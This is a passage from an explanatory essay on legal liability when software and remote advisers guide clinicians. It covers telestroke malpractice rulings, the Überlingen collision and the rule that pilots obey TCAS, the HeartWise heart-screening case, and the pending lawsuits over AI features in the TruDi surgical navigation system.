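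Her husband sued the hospital and the company, and lost before trial. Both sides' experts accepted that treatment at four and a half hours instead of three raised the risk of haemorrhage by only 0.1 per cent. The company's expert concluded that she had a 99.9 per cent chance of bleeding anyway, which doesn't quite follow. Suppose 60 patients in a thousand bleed after early treatment and 61 after late treatment. The delay would then cause one in 61 of the haemorrhages after late treatment, so the chance that a patient who bled would have done so anyway is about 98 per cent. The husband needed to show that this chance was below 50 per cent, so the correction would not have helped him.

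He also could not win by arguing that earlier treatment would have given her a better recovery. His own expert said that only about 30 per cent of patients given tPA do well, and he conceded that the expert could not say she would more likely than not have been one of them. Suppose that prompt treatment gives a patient a 30 per cent chance of a good recovery and late treatment gives 20. The delay has removed a third of the patient's chance, but the claim fails because the patient would probably have done badly either way. The claim also fails for anyone whose chance was below 50 per cent at the start, however careless the delay. Some American states allow damages for a lost chance of recovery, but the Georgia court said it did not need to consider the question.

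Relias Media's *No Liability for Telemedicine Company or Hospital Over Stroke Treatment* presents the case to hospital managers as a model defence. The judgment did little to prevent further harm, because it gave neither the hospital nor the company a financial reason to shorten the queue.

### Claims data and the shortage of rulings

The available counts of claims are small and old. Katz, Kaltsounis and colleagues (2008), in *Patient Safety and Telephone Medicine*, reviewed 32 closed malpractice claims over care given by phone. More than two-thirds alleged a missed diagnosis, and in 44 per cent the patient had died. Fogel and Kvedar (*JAMA*, 2019) searched for reported court cases against telemedicine companies that sell directly to patients and found none. Both studies predate the growth of video appointments during the Covid-19 pandemic. Neither shows how often remote care goes wrong,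 because claims cover only the harms that patients noticed and pursued.

Few of these disputes reach appeal courts, partly because insurers settle many claims, as Essentia did with Warren's son. Patients also often don't know that anybody consulted a second doctor, because informal advice seldom appears in the record. In states that require a doctor-patient relationship, lawyers have little reason to take a case they are likely to lose at the first step. Zacharias and colleagues therefore caution against reading the small number of reported cases as a sign that informal advice is safe.

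### Who is in the room

The remote doctor's liability also depends on who is with the patient. LSU Law Center's *The Telemedicine Physician–Patient Relationship* predicts that if a physician is treating the patient locally, courts will hold that physician mainly responsible and limit the remote doctor's duty to the matter they were consulted on. If the local contact is not a physician, a court is more likely to treat that person as the remote doctor's borrowed servant and hold the remote doctor responsible for all the care. The effect is weaker if another physician supervises the local worker. LSU's *Being the Remote Consultant* warns that the risk is greatest for a consultant who is the only physician involved, and advises such consultants to tell patients in writing who is responsible for their continuing care.

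This section cites no decided case that supports the prediction, which fits some workers better than others. Borrowing a worker depends on the right to control how that person works. A remote doctor who tells an aide where to place a stethoscope and what to ask has that control. Dinter had no such control over Simon, who had her own authority to diagnose and treat, and the Minnesota court based his possible liability on his own decision, not hers.

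A recent Georgia ruling fits the part of the prediction about on-site physicians. In *Buckelew v. Womack* (2025), the state's Court of Appeals upheld a verdict of gross negligence against an emergency physician whose patient had a brain-stem stroke. Expert testimony supported a finding that the physician had failed to give the on-call neurologist critical diagnostic information.

### When the remote adviser is software

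Some clinics already use software as the adviser. In September 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported on clinics in Southern California, run by a startup called Akido Labs, where a medical assistant with limited clinical training sits with the patient. The company's software, ScopeAI, listens to the conversation, suggests questions for the assistant to ask, and proposes diagnoses and a treatment plan. A doctor approves or corrects the plan afterwards, and some patients never speak to a doctor.

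A patient harmed by such a plan has to find a person or company that owed them a duty. The first case is a clinic that buys a service of this kind from an outside company, which sends patient-specific instructions to a nurse. Under Minnesota's test, the company has a weaker argument against owing a duty than Dinter had. It sells the service for nurses to rely on, it receives the details of an identified patient, and it is paid under a contract, so it can hardly call its advice a professional courtesy. The court also applied the same reasoning to a lawyer, so the principle extends beyond doctors.

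The company would use the dissent's argument that a licensed nurse makes the final decision and can always send the patient to an emergency room. That argument is weaker when the worker is less able to disagree, as with a medical assistant who reads questions off a screen and, unlike a nurse practitioner such as Simon, cannot form a rival diagnosis. The company's better defence is that the Minnesota court confined its holding to hospitalists, whose standard of care other hospitalists can describe in court. It is less clear who could testify about what a reasonably careful AI service would have told the nurse. In the 29 states that require a physician–patient relationship, the company could also argue that it is not a physician. If that argument succeeded, the patient would have to sue over a defective product or bring another kind of negligence claim.

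The clinic plainly owes a duty, because the patient is its patient. But if the nurse reasonably followed the instruction, the patient would need to show that the clinic itself was careless, for example by letting undertrained staff use the service. Without that proof, in a state that does not hold the company liable, the patient is in the same position as the one whose careful paediatrician followed a careless neurologist.

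The Texas cases suggest that the liability of a physician whose name is on the service depends on what the physician did. A physician who approves a particular patient's plan is doing what Rodriguez did, and very likely owes that patient a duty. The service's medical director, if they never see the case, is more like an on-call doctor who was never called, but might still be liable for supervising the service badly.

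When a physician reviews the plan only after the appointment, liability can depend on when the harm occurs. Suppose a patient describes pressure in the chest, the software suggests acid reflux, and the assistant sends the patient home at ten in the morning. The physician approves the plan at four without reading it properly. If the patient had a heart attack at noon, the careless review did not cause it, just as the delay in Georgia did not cause the haemorrhage. The patient's best claim is then against the clinic, for letting people leave before a physician has looked at their case. If the heart attack came at midnight, the physician could have called the patient back, so the claim against the physician is much stronger. A doctor may owe a duty even to a patient who has already gone home, since the court in Dyll's case revived the claim although the parties disputed whether Lection had left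 before Dyll gave his opinion.

Akido makes the software and runs the clinics, so it cannot blame an outside supplier, and it can correct the software after a mistake. Its system works from a transcript of the appointment, so a patient's lawyer could compare what the patient said with what the software proposed and what the physician changed. Nobody could make that comparison for Simon's call to Dinter, which the two sides remembered differently. The reviewing physician is the one whose licence is at risk, and whether that is fair depends on how many plans the company expects the physician to approve in an hour.

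## The Überlingen collision and machines that command pilots

A clinician can usually reject a program's recommendation, at least on paper. Airline pilots must climb at once if the cockpit's collision-avoidance system instructs them to, even when an air traffic controller has just told them to descend. International rules did not make this clear until after 1 July 2002, when two aircraft collided over southern Germany because one crew had followed the system and the other had followed the controller.

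### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last safeguard for when controllers let two aircraft get too close. It needs no help from the ground. Each aircraft carries a transponder, a radio that answers signals from other aircraft. The TCAS computer uses these answers to work out the other aircraft's distance, direction and altitude, and how fast the gap is closing. Every second, it recalculates the time left until the two aircraft are closest.

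At cruising height, the collision-avoidance system gives its first warning about 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest to each other. A recorded voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre. At about 35 seconds comes a "resolution advisory", which is an order despite its name. The voice calls "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", and the instruments show the required rate, normally 1,500 feet per minute. The two aircraft's computers coordinate so that one crew is ordered to climb and the other to descend. Later orders can raise the rate to 2,500 feet per minute. The version on both aircraft in 2002 could also reverse an order if one crew disobeyed it and both aircraft were climbing or both were descending.

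TCAS follows fixed rules and does not learn. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a specification that includes the algorithms, and every manufacturer must follow it. The same measurements therefore always lead to the same order.

### The collision, second by second

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers, most of them very young, and nine crew. A Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying for DHL from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, in German airspace that controllers in Zurich handled for Skyguide, a company almost entirely owned by the Swiss state. Only one controller was working, because the other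 had gone to rest, a night-time habit that managers had tolerated for years.

Times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders a fast descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | The pilot starts down; TCAS: "Climb, climb" | TCAS: "Descend, descend" |
| 21:34:58 | | The captain switches off the autopilot and starts down |
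| 21:34:59 | The copilot points out the order to climb; the instructor answers, "He is guiding us down" | |
| 21:35:02 | The pilot pulls back, and the descent stops steepening | |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend, then reports traffic on the right | |
| 21:35:05 | The pilot pushes forward again | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "Increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
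| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "Increase climb"; the copilot: "It says 'climb'!" | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when TCAS ordered them to climb, so obeying it meant reversing a descent that a controller had just ordered. The copilot who twice drew attention to the climb order had no official role on the flight and was sitting behind the commander. The controller added to the confusion by telling the crew that the Boeing was on their right when their display showed it on their left.

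The controller could not see what TCAS had ordered because the equipment for sending those orders to the ground automatically was not yet in use. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after TCAS ordered it and 13 seconds before the collision.

Either instruction would probably have prevented the crash if only one aircraft had descended. Both lost about 1,100 feet in the last 36 seconds, so if either the Tupolev or the Boeing had stayed level, they would have missed each other by several hundred feet.

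### Conflicting rules on conflicting orders

BFU listed the Tupolev crew's descent as an immediate cause. It also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete, not standardised and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had warned in an attachment to one standard that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against a TCAS order. But its operating procedures described the system as an aid to pilots, who could still use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The procedures allowed pilots to follow TCAS instead of a controller's instruction, but did not clearly require it.

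Other guidance was firmer. In 1998 Europe's joint aviation authorities told airlines, in a note to a training leaflet, that a pilot with conflicting orders should follow TCAS. The FAA advised crews in 2001 to respond to TCAS immediately unless that would endanger the flight or they could see the other aircraft well enough to avoid it. In effect, a crew that did not respond took over responsibility for a safe outcome.

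The Tupolev's flight manual ranked looking out of the window and carrying out controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and called TCAS an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide, available in Russian, required pilots to follow a TCAS order that conflicted with a controller's clearance, but it introduced the system as a backup to air traffic control. A pilot who knew only the flight manual had good reason to obey the controller.

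The rules for controllers were more precise. Once a pilot reported following a TCAS order, the controller had to stop giving contrary instructions. The controller became responsible again for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by its manoeuvre only when the pilot reported being back on the cleared route and the controller acknowledged the report. The rules had a weakness, since the handover began only when a busy crew made a radio call.

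According to *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a website for pilots, American-trained crews had always given TCAS priority over controllers, and ICAO now agrees.

Giving the controller priority over TCAS would not have prevented the collision. The Boeing's crew had received no instruction from Zurich to descend or stay level, so they would still have obeyed TCAS. A controller instructs one crew at a time, whereas TCAS gives both crews coordinated orders at almost the same moment. This coordination only helps if both crews obey, which is the strongest reason to give TCAS priority.

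### Who answered in court

By law, the BFU investigates only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, but its report criticised almost everyone involved. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* describes Skyguide as the most criticised party and reports that the company accepted it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly.

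The controller never stood trial, and in 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed him. In September 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three managers received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth employee was fined. Criminal blame therefore fell on people who had decided how the night shift worked, rather than on the controller.

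Bashkirian Airlines sued Germany, which argued that Skyguide should be liable. A German court ruled against the state on 27 July 2006, according to RFE/RL's *Germany Ordered To Pay Russian Airline For 2002 Collision* (2006). Business Recorder quotes the court as finding that the "sovereign task of securing air space" had never effectively passed to Switzerland. A state that hands a safety function to a contractor may remain liable for it, although this was only a first-instance ruling. Germany appealed, and the two sides settled in 2013 before the appeal court ruled.

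The passengers' families also sued the makers of TCAS. They first sued in New Jersey, but a federal judge sent the case to Spain because it had little connection with the state. In 2007 relatives of 30 of the dead sued Honeywell, based in New Jersey, and Aviation Communications and Surveillance Systems (ACSS), based in Arizona, in Barcelona. Spain's Supreme Court, the Tribunal Supremo, gave the final judgment in *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015). The three courts that heard the case disagreed about the defects and the blame.

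| Court | Defects found | Who shared the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona trial court, 2010 | Pilot's guide | Control centre 60%, Tupolev's pilot 20%, makers 20% |
| Barcelona appeal court, 2012 | Design, manufacture and pilot's guide | Makers alone |
| Supreme Court, 2015 | Manufacture and pilot's guide | Makers and control centre |

The design claim concerned how TCAS reverses its orders. When the Tupolev descended against its order, TCAS could have ordered the Boeing to climb instead, but the algorithm required a height difference of at least 100 feet to reverse an order. In 2000, engineers had proposed a change. The appeal court held that the makers should have adopted it. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the makers could sell only what the FAA had approved. The FAA did not approve an improved version of the change until April 2009, almost seven years after the crash.

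That reasoning is fair to the makers, but it left nobody in the case to answer for the algorithm, because the families had not sued the regulator that prescribed it.

The finding of a manufacturing defect is the most doubtful. The appeal court decided that the aircraft had been more than 100 feet apart for long enough to allow a reversal, but that the equipment had processed the altitude data too slowly to order one. The makers argued that the German investigators had found the opposite. The Tribunal Supremo checked only whether the appeal court's reading of the evidence was arbitrary, held that it was not, and did not decide who was right.

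The judges treated the finding on the guide similarly. ACSS could point to the passage requiring pilots to follow TCAS, but the trial court had concluded that the guide did not make the system's absolute priority clear. It had also concluded that this vagueness carried over into the airlines' manuals and training. The German investigators had also recommended a clearer guide. It remains uncertain whether better wording would have changed what the Tupolev's crew did.

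The Supreme Court accepted that the crew were not to blame, relying on reasoning from the Swiss criminal judgments. The controller had sounded certain and seemed to have an overview of the traffic. He had also reported an aircraft on the right, which gave the crew reason to think there was a second one that TCAS had not detected. The airline was still liable, because international rules make carriers compensate passengers' families up to certain limits without proof of fault. Another court had already ordered it to pay.

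How much each maker owed depended on its home state's law. The appeal court had awarded $3 million per victim in most cases, half from each company. Arizona uses several liability, so each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, and a court can assign a share to someone outside the case. The Supreme Court put the control centre's share at half, so ACSS owed $750,000 instead of $1.5 million. New Jersey does not let a court assign fault to someone outside the case, so Honeywell still owed its full $1.5 million to families who had not already settled with it. Those families would receive $2.25 million per victim from the two makers and would have to seek the rest from Skyguide.

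### What a clear rule does to blame

The Boeing's crew did what TCAS ordered, and only their conduct escaped criticism. The training guidance gave investigators a standard for judging the crew's response. It said a pilot should begin to respond within five seconds, changing vertical speed with an acceleration of about a quarter of normal gravity. The captain began within about two seconds, though more gently than that. Nurses have no comparably exact test of how well they followed an alert.

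A rule that pilots must follow the machine over the controller therefore protects a pilot who obeys it. An inquiry would instead ask whether the airline trained the crew, whether the manufacturer built the equipment to specification and explained it clearly, and whether the regulator chose a good algorithm. The rule also makes a pilot who disobeys easier to blame. After Überlingen, a crew given the same conflicting orders could no longer rely on a manual that put controllers first.

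Five conditions make it reasonable to demand this obedience. Clinical AI meets some of them only in part and others hardly at all.

- **Certification.** The FAA approves the algorithm itself, and every maker has to use it. Regulators review some clinical AI as medical devices, but each company designs its own model.
- **A narrow task.** TCAS has one job, and a few radio measurements supply nearly everything it needs. A dose calculator comes close to this. A sepsis alert does not, because the right treatment depends on facts that the program may lack.
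- **Coordinated orders.** TCAS computers agree on who climbs and who descends. A hospital may use programs from several companies, and nothing makes their instructions consistent with each other or with a physician's orders.
- **Recorded data.** The Boeing's TCAS computer burned, but investigators recovered some of its data from the Tupolev's. Hospital systems usually log alerts and overrides, so clinical AI partly meets this condition. The logs seldom show what the nurse saw at the bedside or whom they asked.
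- **Training.** ICAO's guidance called for simulator practice in responding to TCAS orders. The Tupolev's pilots had taken TCAS courses, but none of the crew had rehearsed whole flights together in a simulator. The nurses whom Wells and Park describe often lacked even basic guidance on their AI tools.

Hospitals could improve most of these, but two differences would remain. A pilot who ignores TCAS may turn the other crew's correct response into a collision, whereas a nurse who ignores an alert does not make anyone else's instruction dangerous. A mistaken order can also do more harm in a hospital. Following an unnecessary TCAS order for 35 seconds moves an aircraft less than 900 feet, and the pilot then returns to the assigned altitude, but unnecessary intravenous fluid can fill a dialysis patient's lungs.

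For these reasons, a rule that alerts take precedence would be hard to justify for most of what clinical AI does now. It comes closest to fitting narrow calculations, such as converting a weight into a dose under a written protocol, with an exception like the pilot's for plainly unsafe orders. Proposals to shield clinicians who must use AI would give them the protection that pilots have, but hospitals cannot yet provide the conditions that justify it. If the sepsis alert had taken strict precedence, Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to follow it, would have been safe from blame for giving the fluids, but his patient would have been in more danger.

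## Two lawsuits over software that guided clinicians

The families of the Überlingen victims won damages from the makers of TCAS partly because the pilot's guide was unclear. Patients in the United States who blame software for a clinician's mistake have had more trouble holding its maker liable. In Alabama, a widow sued a company whose software had rated her husband's heart measurements as normal a few weeks before he died of a heart condition. In Texas, two women who had strokes after sinus surgery blame the AI in the system that guided their surgeon.

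### The heart screening in Albertville

Joshua Sampson's father died in December 2014, aged 56, of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether anyone had inherited it. Sampson's sister, a nurse, recommended Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, that offered a heart-screening programme licensed from HeartWise, a Texas company. Sampson was 29 when he went there on 21 August 2015. The Supreme Court of Alabama described what followed in its May 2023 judgment, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, reproduced on Justia.

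The clinic's staff gave Sampson the full set of tests, including an electrocardiogram (EKG) and a limited ultrasound of the heart's main pumping chamber. They sent the measurements to HeartWise in Austin, where employees typed them into the company's software. The software compared each result with screening rules from a University of Minnesota centre and marked it "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor reviewed the data before the report went back to the clinic.

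On 18 September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and his mother. It recommended changes to his weight, diet, smoking and sleep, and listed the ultrasound measurements as normal. His mother testified that he asked whether he was healthy and could go on and live his life, and that the nurse practitioner said yes. On 5 October he collapsed at home while working on a construction project and died that day. A private autopsy found that hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital thickening of the heart muscle, had disturbed his heart's rhythm.

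Jeffrey Saylor, one of the two family doctors who owned the clinic, had read the EKG himself and found it normal. One of the family's experts accepted his reading, but the other, a cardiologist, said the trace was so poor that the clinic should have repeated it. Saylor also testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. He believed that only the measurements had gone to Austin.

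The software applied rules that people had written, unlike modern AI, but the clinic used it as many clinics now use AI. Staff entered data, the program returned a label, and a licensed worker passed the label on to the patient. The label "normal" is also a kind of instruction, because it implies that the clinician has nothing more to look for.

### What the court decided

Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic, Saylor and the other owner, William Nixon. She had also sued a nurse, but the parties agreed to drop that claim. She accused all remaining defendants of negligence, and HeartWise and the clinic of fraud as well. In 2022 the trial judge gave all of them summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. The Supreme Court of Alabama reversed about half of that decision.

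| Defendant | Negligence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| HeartWise | Dismissal upheld | Revived, 8–1 |
| Isaac Health, the clinic | Revived, 7–2 | Dismissal upheld |
| Nixon and Saylor | Revived, 7–2 | She made no such claim |

The negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors survived because of a procedural mistake. They had asked for summary judgment only on fraud, and had said in a filing that their motion did not address malpractice. The trial judge dismissed the malpractice claims anyway, so the widow never had a chance to defend them. The two dissenters thought she should have asked the trial judge to correct the error before she appealed. None of the justices considered whether the doctors had been careless, so the case does not establish that a doctor who relies on a program's "normal" result falls below the standard of care.

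The fraud claim against HeartWise concerned its advertising, including a brochure that promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for heart attacks and other conditions. To win, the widow had to show that her husband relied on such statements when he chose the clinic. His mother testified that the family had looked at HeartWise's website together, but she could not say what he had read. She thought he would have gone there on his sister's advice alone. On the clinic's form, he had named his sister as his source and left the "internet" box blank. Justice Cook, who dissented on this point, thought that was enough to defeat the claim, but the other justices thought a jury should decide.

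The fraud claim against the clinic rested on a sign and brochures in its waiting room. It failed because Sampson saw them only after arriving for his appointment. The court did not decide whether HeartWise's advertising was false or had contributed to his death, because the defendants had not raised either point before the trial judge.

### The licence agreement

HeartWise argued that it owed Sampson no duty to diagnose or treat him, citing its licence agreement with the clinic. The agreement made HeartWise responsible for processing patient reports "to aid physician in patient care". The clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and nothing in the agreement restricted it from practising medicine as it had before.

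Sampson never signed this agreement, but the court used it to work out what HeartWise owed him. His widow had relied on an Alabama case about a child electrocuted by a vending machine at a motel. The court in that case had let a jury decide whether the distributor was liable, because the child's parents had evidence that the distributor had promised the motel to keep the machine safe. Under that rule, a company's duty to outsiders depends on what it promised its customer. The judges in Sampson's case accepted that a mistake in a HeartWise report could foreseeably injure a patient. But they found that HeartWise could have made such a mistake only by entering measurements incorrectly or having inaccurate rules in its software. The widow's complaint instead alleged failures to read the scans properly, diagnose the condition and refer Sampson to a cardiologist, all of which the agreement left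 to the doctors.

In Alabama, a software company can therefore limit its liability to patients by promising the clinic very little. In Minnesota, under the rule in Dinter's case, the patient would have needed to show only that HeartWise could foresee that the clinic would rely on its reports. HeartWise plainly could, since the reports had no other purpose.

The widow would probably still have lost on the evidence she had. Neither of her experts said the software should have flagged a problem. The cardiologist said the programme suited people in their fifties and a 29-year-old should never have been in it, and he blamed the clinic for that. On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the programme badly when it chose the tests, but she had not put this in her complaint, and no expert had testified to it.

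The court's last reason is more troubling. The complaint alleged mistakes in medical care, which Alabama's malpractice statute governs. Both sides agreed that the statute did not cover HeartWise because it was not a health-care provider, so the court concluded that HeartWise could not be at fault for those mistakes. On a broad reading, a company whose software did most of a diagnosis could escape malpractice law because it is not a provider, and ordinary negligence law because diagnosis is medical care. A later court could avoid that result, since the judges had already treated data entry and the accuracy of the rules as HeartWise's responsibility.

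HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets. But unlike an X-ray, the software labelled results "normal". The agreement left medical judgement to the doctors, who never exercised it on the ultrasound images. A clause like this settles who will be blamed for a missed diagnosis, and a clinic that signs one needs a routine to make sure a doctor actually looks at the images.

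### What TruDi shows the surgeon

In a sinuplasty, a surgeon treats chronic sinusitis by inflating a small balloon in the opening of a blocked sinus. The surgeon works close to the brain, the eyes and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the head. The TruDi Navigation System tracks the position of the instruments and displays it on a model of the patient's head made from CT or MR scans. The system's accuracy specification is 2 mm, according to a summary filed with the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States.

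In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added two AI features to the system, which Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology* names as TruSeg and TruPath. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the software uses machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and to calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

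The surgeon holds the instrument and can ignore the display. But the surgeon needs the system because the carotid artery is hidden behind bone, so a wrong position on the screen is hard to notice.

### The two Texas suits

Erin Ralph had a sinuplasty in Fort Worth on 23 June 2022. She later suffered a stroke, spent five days in intensive care and had part of her skull removed to give her brain room to swell. She alleges in her lawsuit that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, Marc Dean, and that this caused an injury to a carotid artery. In court, her lawyer cited Dean's records as evidence that the surgeon had not realised the instruments were close to that artery.

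Dean also operated on Donna Fernihough, in May 2023. Her lawsuit says her carotid artery "blew", spraying blood as far as an Acclarent representative who was watching, and that she had a stroke the same day. She blames the decision to add AI to TruDi. The suit says that Acclarent's president wanted the AI as a marketing tool, that Dean warned the company of unresolved problems, and that the company aimed for only 80 per cent accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave that warning, and the material supporting the claim is under a court protective order.

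Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and any alleged injury. Both suits were still pending in February 2026, and published accounts since then report no ruling on whether the AI was at fault.

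### Counting injuries before and after the AI

The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi in the roughly three years it was on the market without AI, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since the AI was added, the agency has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. Most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were.

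Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. The rise would mean little if surgeons had also used TruDi nine times as often, and the reports do not show how many operations there were. Several reports may describe one incident. Manufacturers, hospitals and lawyers may report more readily once a product has attracted attention. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail and cannot be used alone to place blame. Integra says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

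A recall in September 2023 showed that the display could be wrong. Acclarent had found a mismatch between the real position of the tip of a curette, an instrument used for scraping, and its position on the screen. Possible consequences include leaking cerebrospinal fluid, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull (FDA, 2023). The recall began after both operations. Its stated reason concerns a curette used with a particular software version and does not mention the AI, whereas the two women's suits describe balloon procedures.

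Both women say, in effect, that the surgeon did not know where the instrument was. Tracking the instrument is TruDi's original function, and the AI was added to label anatomy and plan routes. To win a claim about the AI, each woman will have to show either that it made the tracking worse or that a wrong label or route led Dean to the artery. If only the tracking was at fault, they could still have an ordinary claim against the manufacturer over a faulty instrument.

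### Evidence that only the company has

A nurse's mistake usually appears in the patient's record, but a program's mistake may be visible only in the company's test results, which patients generally cannot see until they have sued.

In August 2023 Ralph asked a Texas judge to let her question Acclarent and read its documents before she filed a lawsuit. She used a state rule that lets a judge order someone to testify so that a possible claim can be investigated. She had already obtained some information from Dean and from the company that monitored her nerves during the operation. eDiscovery Today's *Mandamus Relief Granted for Presuit Deposition and Production Order* (2024) reports that her lawyers called product-liability cases expensive and time-consuming and did not want to file one unnecessarily. The trial judge granted her request.

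The Texas Court of Appeals in Fort Worth reversed the order on 7 June 2024, two weeks before Ralph's deadline for suing. It held that she had repeated the rule's wording without giving facts, and had not shown that the benefit of the questioning outweighed the burden on the company. Her lawyer had also admitted that some evidence of defects was already available. The court ordered her to pay the costs (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024).

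The court had good reason to be strict, because without limits anyone could search a company's files by threatening to sue. But the ruling meant Ralph had to sue before she could find out whether the AI was to blame. She filed suit in Dallas County that year.

### Routes to the company

A patient who sues a software company for negligence must prove that its engineers or managers were careless. Product liability, which covers three kinds of defect, is usually the better route because it depends on the condition of the product rather than on anyone's conduct.

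- A manufacturing defect means that one unit differs from its intended design. This seldom fits software, since every copy is the same, although a corrupted installation might count.
- A design defect means that the whole product line is unreasonably dangerous. In Texas the patient must also show that a safer alternative design was available. One of the TruDi suits suggests an obvious candidate, since it says the product was "arguably safer before" the AI.
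- A failure to warn means that the company did not give adequate notice of a danger it knew or should have known about.

These claims depend on the software being a "product", which courts have traditionally taken to mean a physical thing. TruDi comes with an emitter, a tracker and a workstation, so a court would have little difficulty treating it as a product. HeartWise sold the clinic a service that returned a report, and Sampson's widow did not bring a product claim. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial court in Florida held in May 2025 that a chatbot can be a product for the purpose of a design claim, even though the company's terms of service disclaimed it. The case settled in January 2026 before any appeal court could review that ruling (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026, *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*), so other judges are free to disagree. The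 European Union has settled the question with a new product-liability law that covers software.

The patient must also sue the right company. Texas law generally protects a firm that sold a product without making it, so Acclarent's claim to be only a distributor matters. The FDA's recall record lists Acclarent under "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer", but that heading covers both recalling firms and manufacturers, so it doesn't show whether Acclarent made the product.

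Ralph also feared that federal law would block her claim. A federal statute bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from the FDA's, and a state-law jury verdict can count as such a requirement, depending on how the device reached the market. For the riskiest devices, the FDA examines evidence of safety and effectiveness before it grants premarket approval. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that this approval blocks most state claims. Many other devices go through a lighter process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Crowell & Moring's *Medical Device Lawsuit Watch* (2008) explains that this process does not create device-specific requirements, so under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) it does not block state claims.

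TruDi went through the 510(k) process, so Ralph's claim should survive the preemption objection. Claims over other devices still fail because of it. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maryland dismissed a woman's suit over a brain-stimulation implant, according to Mealey's *Maryland Federal Judge Finds Claims In Defective Medical Device Case Are Preempted* (2026).

Most AI devices now reach the market by showing that they are similar to an earlier device, which Reuters reports often had no AI in it. Most makers do not have to test these devices on patients. That lighter review leaves the makers open to state lawsuits, so juries may examine a product more closely than the regulator did.

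### The learned intermediary

A company that sells a prescription drug or medical device usually does not have to warn the patient directly. Under the learned intermediary rule, it meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the clinician, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks. The clinician must then tell the patient what matters, and is liable under malpractice and informed-consent law for failing to do so. The rule is a defence only against failure-to-warn claims, so the company can still be liable for a defective design even if its warnings were adequate.

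Etkin and Joralemon, lawyers at Harvard and Berkeley, argue that the rule works differently depending on whom the AI advises. When the software advises a clinician, for example by flagging a drug interaction in the patient's record, the clinician is still an intermediary, and the rule may protect the developer. When a chatbot advises a patient directly, there is no intermediary, so the developer loses that protection. They leave aside a third arrangement, a pilot in Utah in which an AI renews prescriptions.

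Nurses, paramedics and surgeons who act on software fall under the first arrangement, where the protection is open to challenge. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) gives two reasons for the rule: the clinician was supposed to be better able than the patient to understand the risks, and the manufacturer had no practical way to reach patients. The paper argues that generative AI undermines the first reason, because it can invent a fluent chain of evidence that a busy clinician is less able to check than the developer is. *Beyond Automation* (2026) similarly finds the rule strained when one clinician cannot realistically verify how the system behaves.

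The objection applies to TruDi too, though with less force. A surgeon cannot check how the AI picked a route, but can understand a warning that the displayed position may be off by several millimetres and that the surgeon must confirm it by other means. That warning would be useful, and under the learned intermediary rule it would also move much of the responsibility to the surgeon. A general warning to "verify all outputs" moves the responsibility without giving the surgeon useful information, and courts should not treat it as adequate.

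If Dean warned Acclarent about the AI, as Fernihough alleges, the company knew of the danger, which would help her design claim. But the same allegation could hurt her failure-to-warn claim, because such claims usually fail if the clinician already knew what the warning would have said. Dean also received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of it connected with TruDi. The rule assumes that the clinician makes an independent judgement on the patient's behalf, and Fernihough could argue that a paid consultant to the maker is poorly placed to do so.

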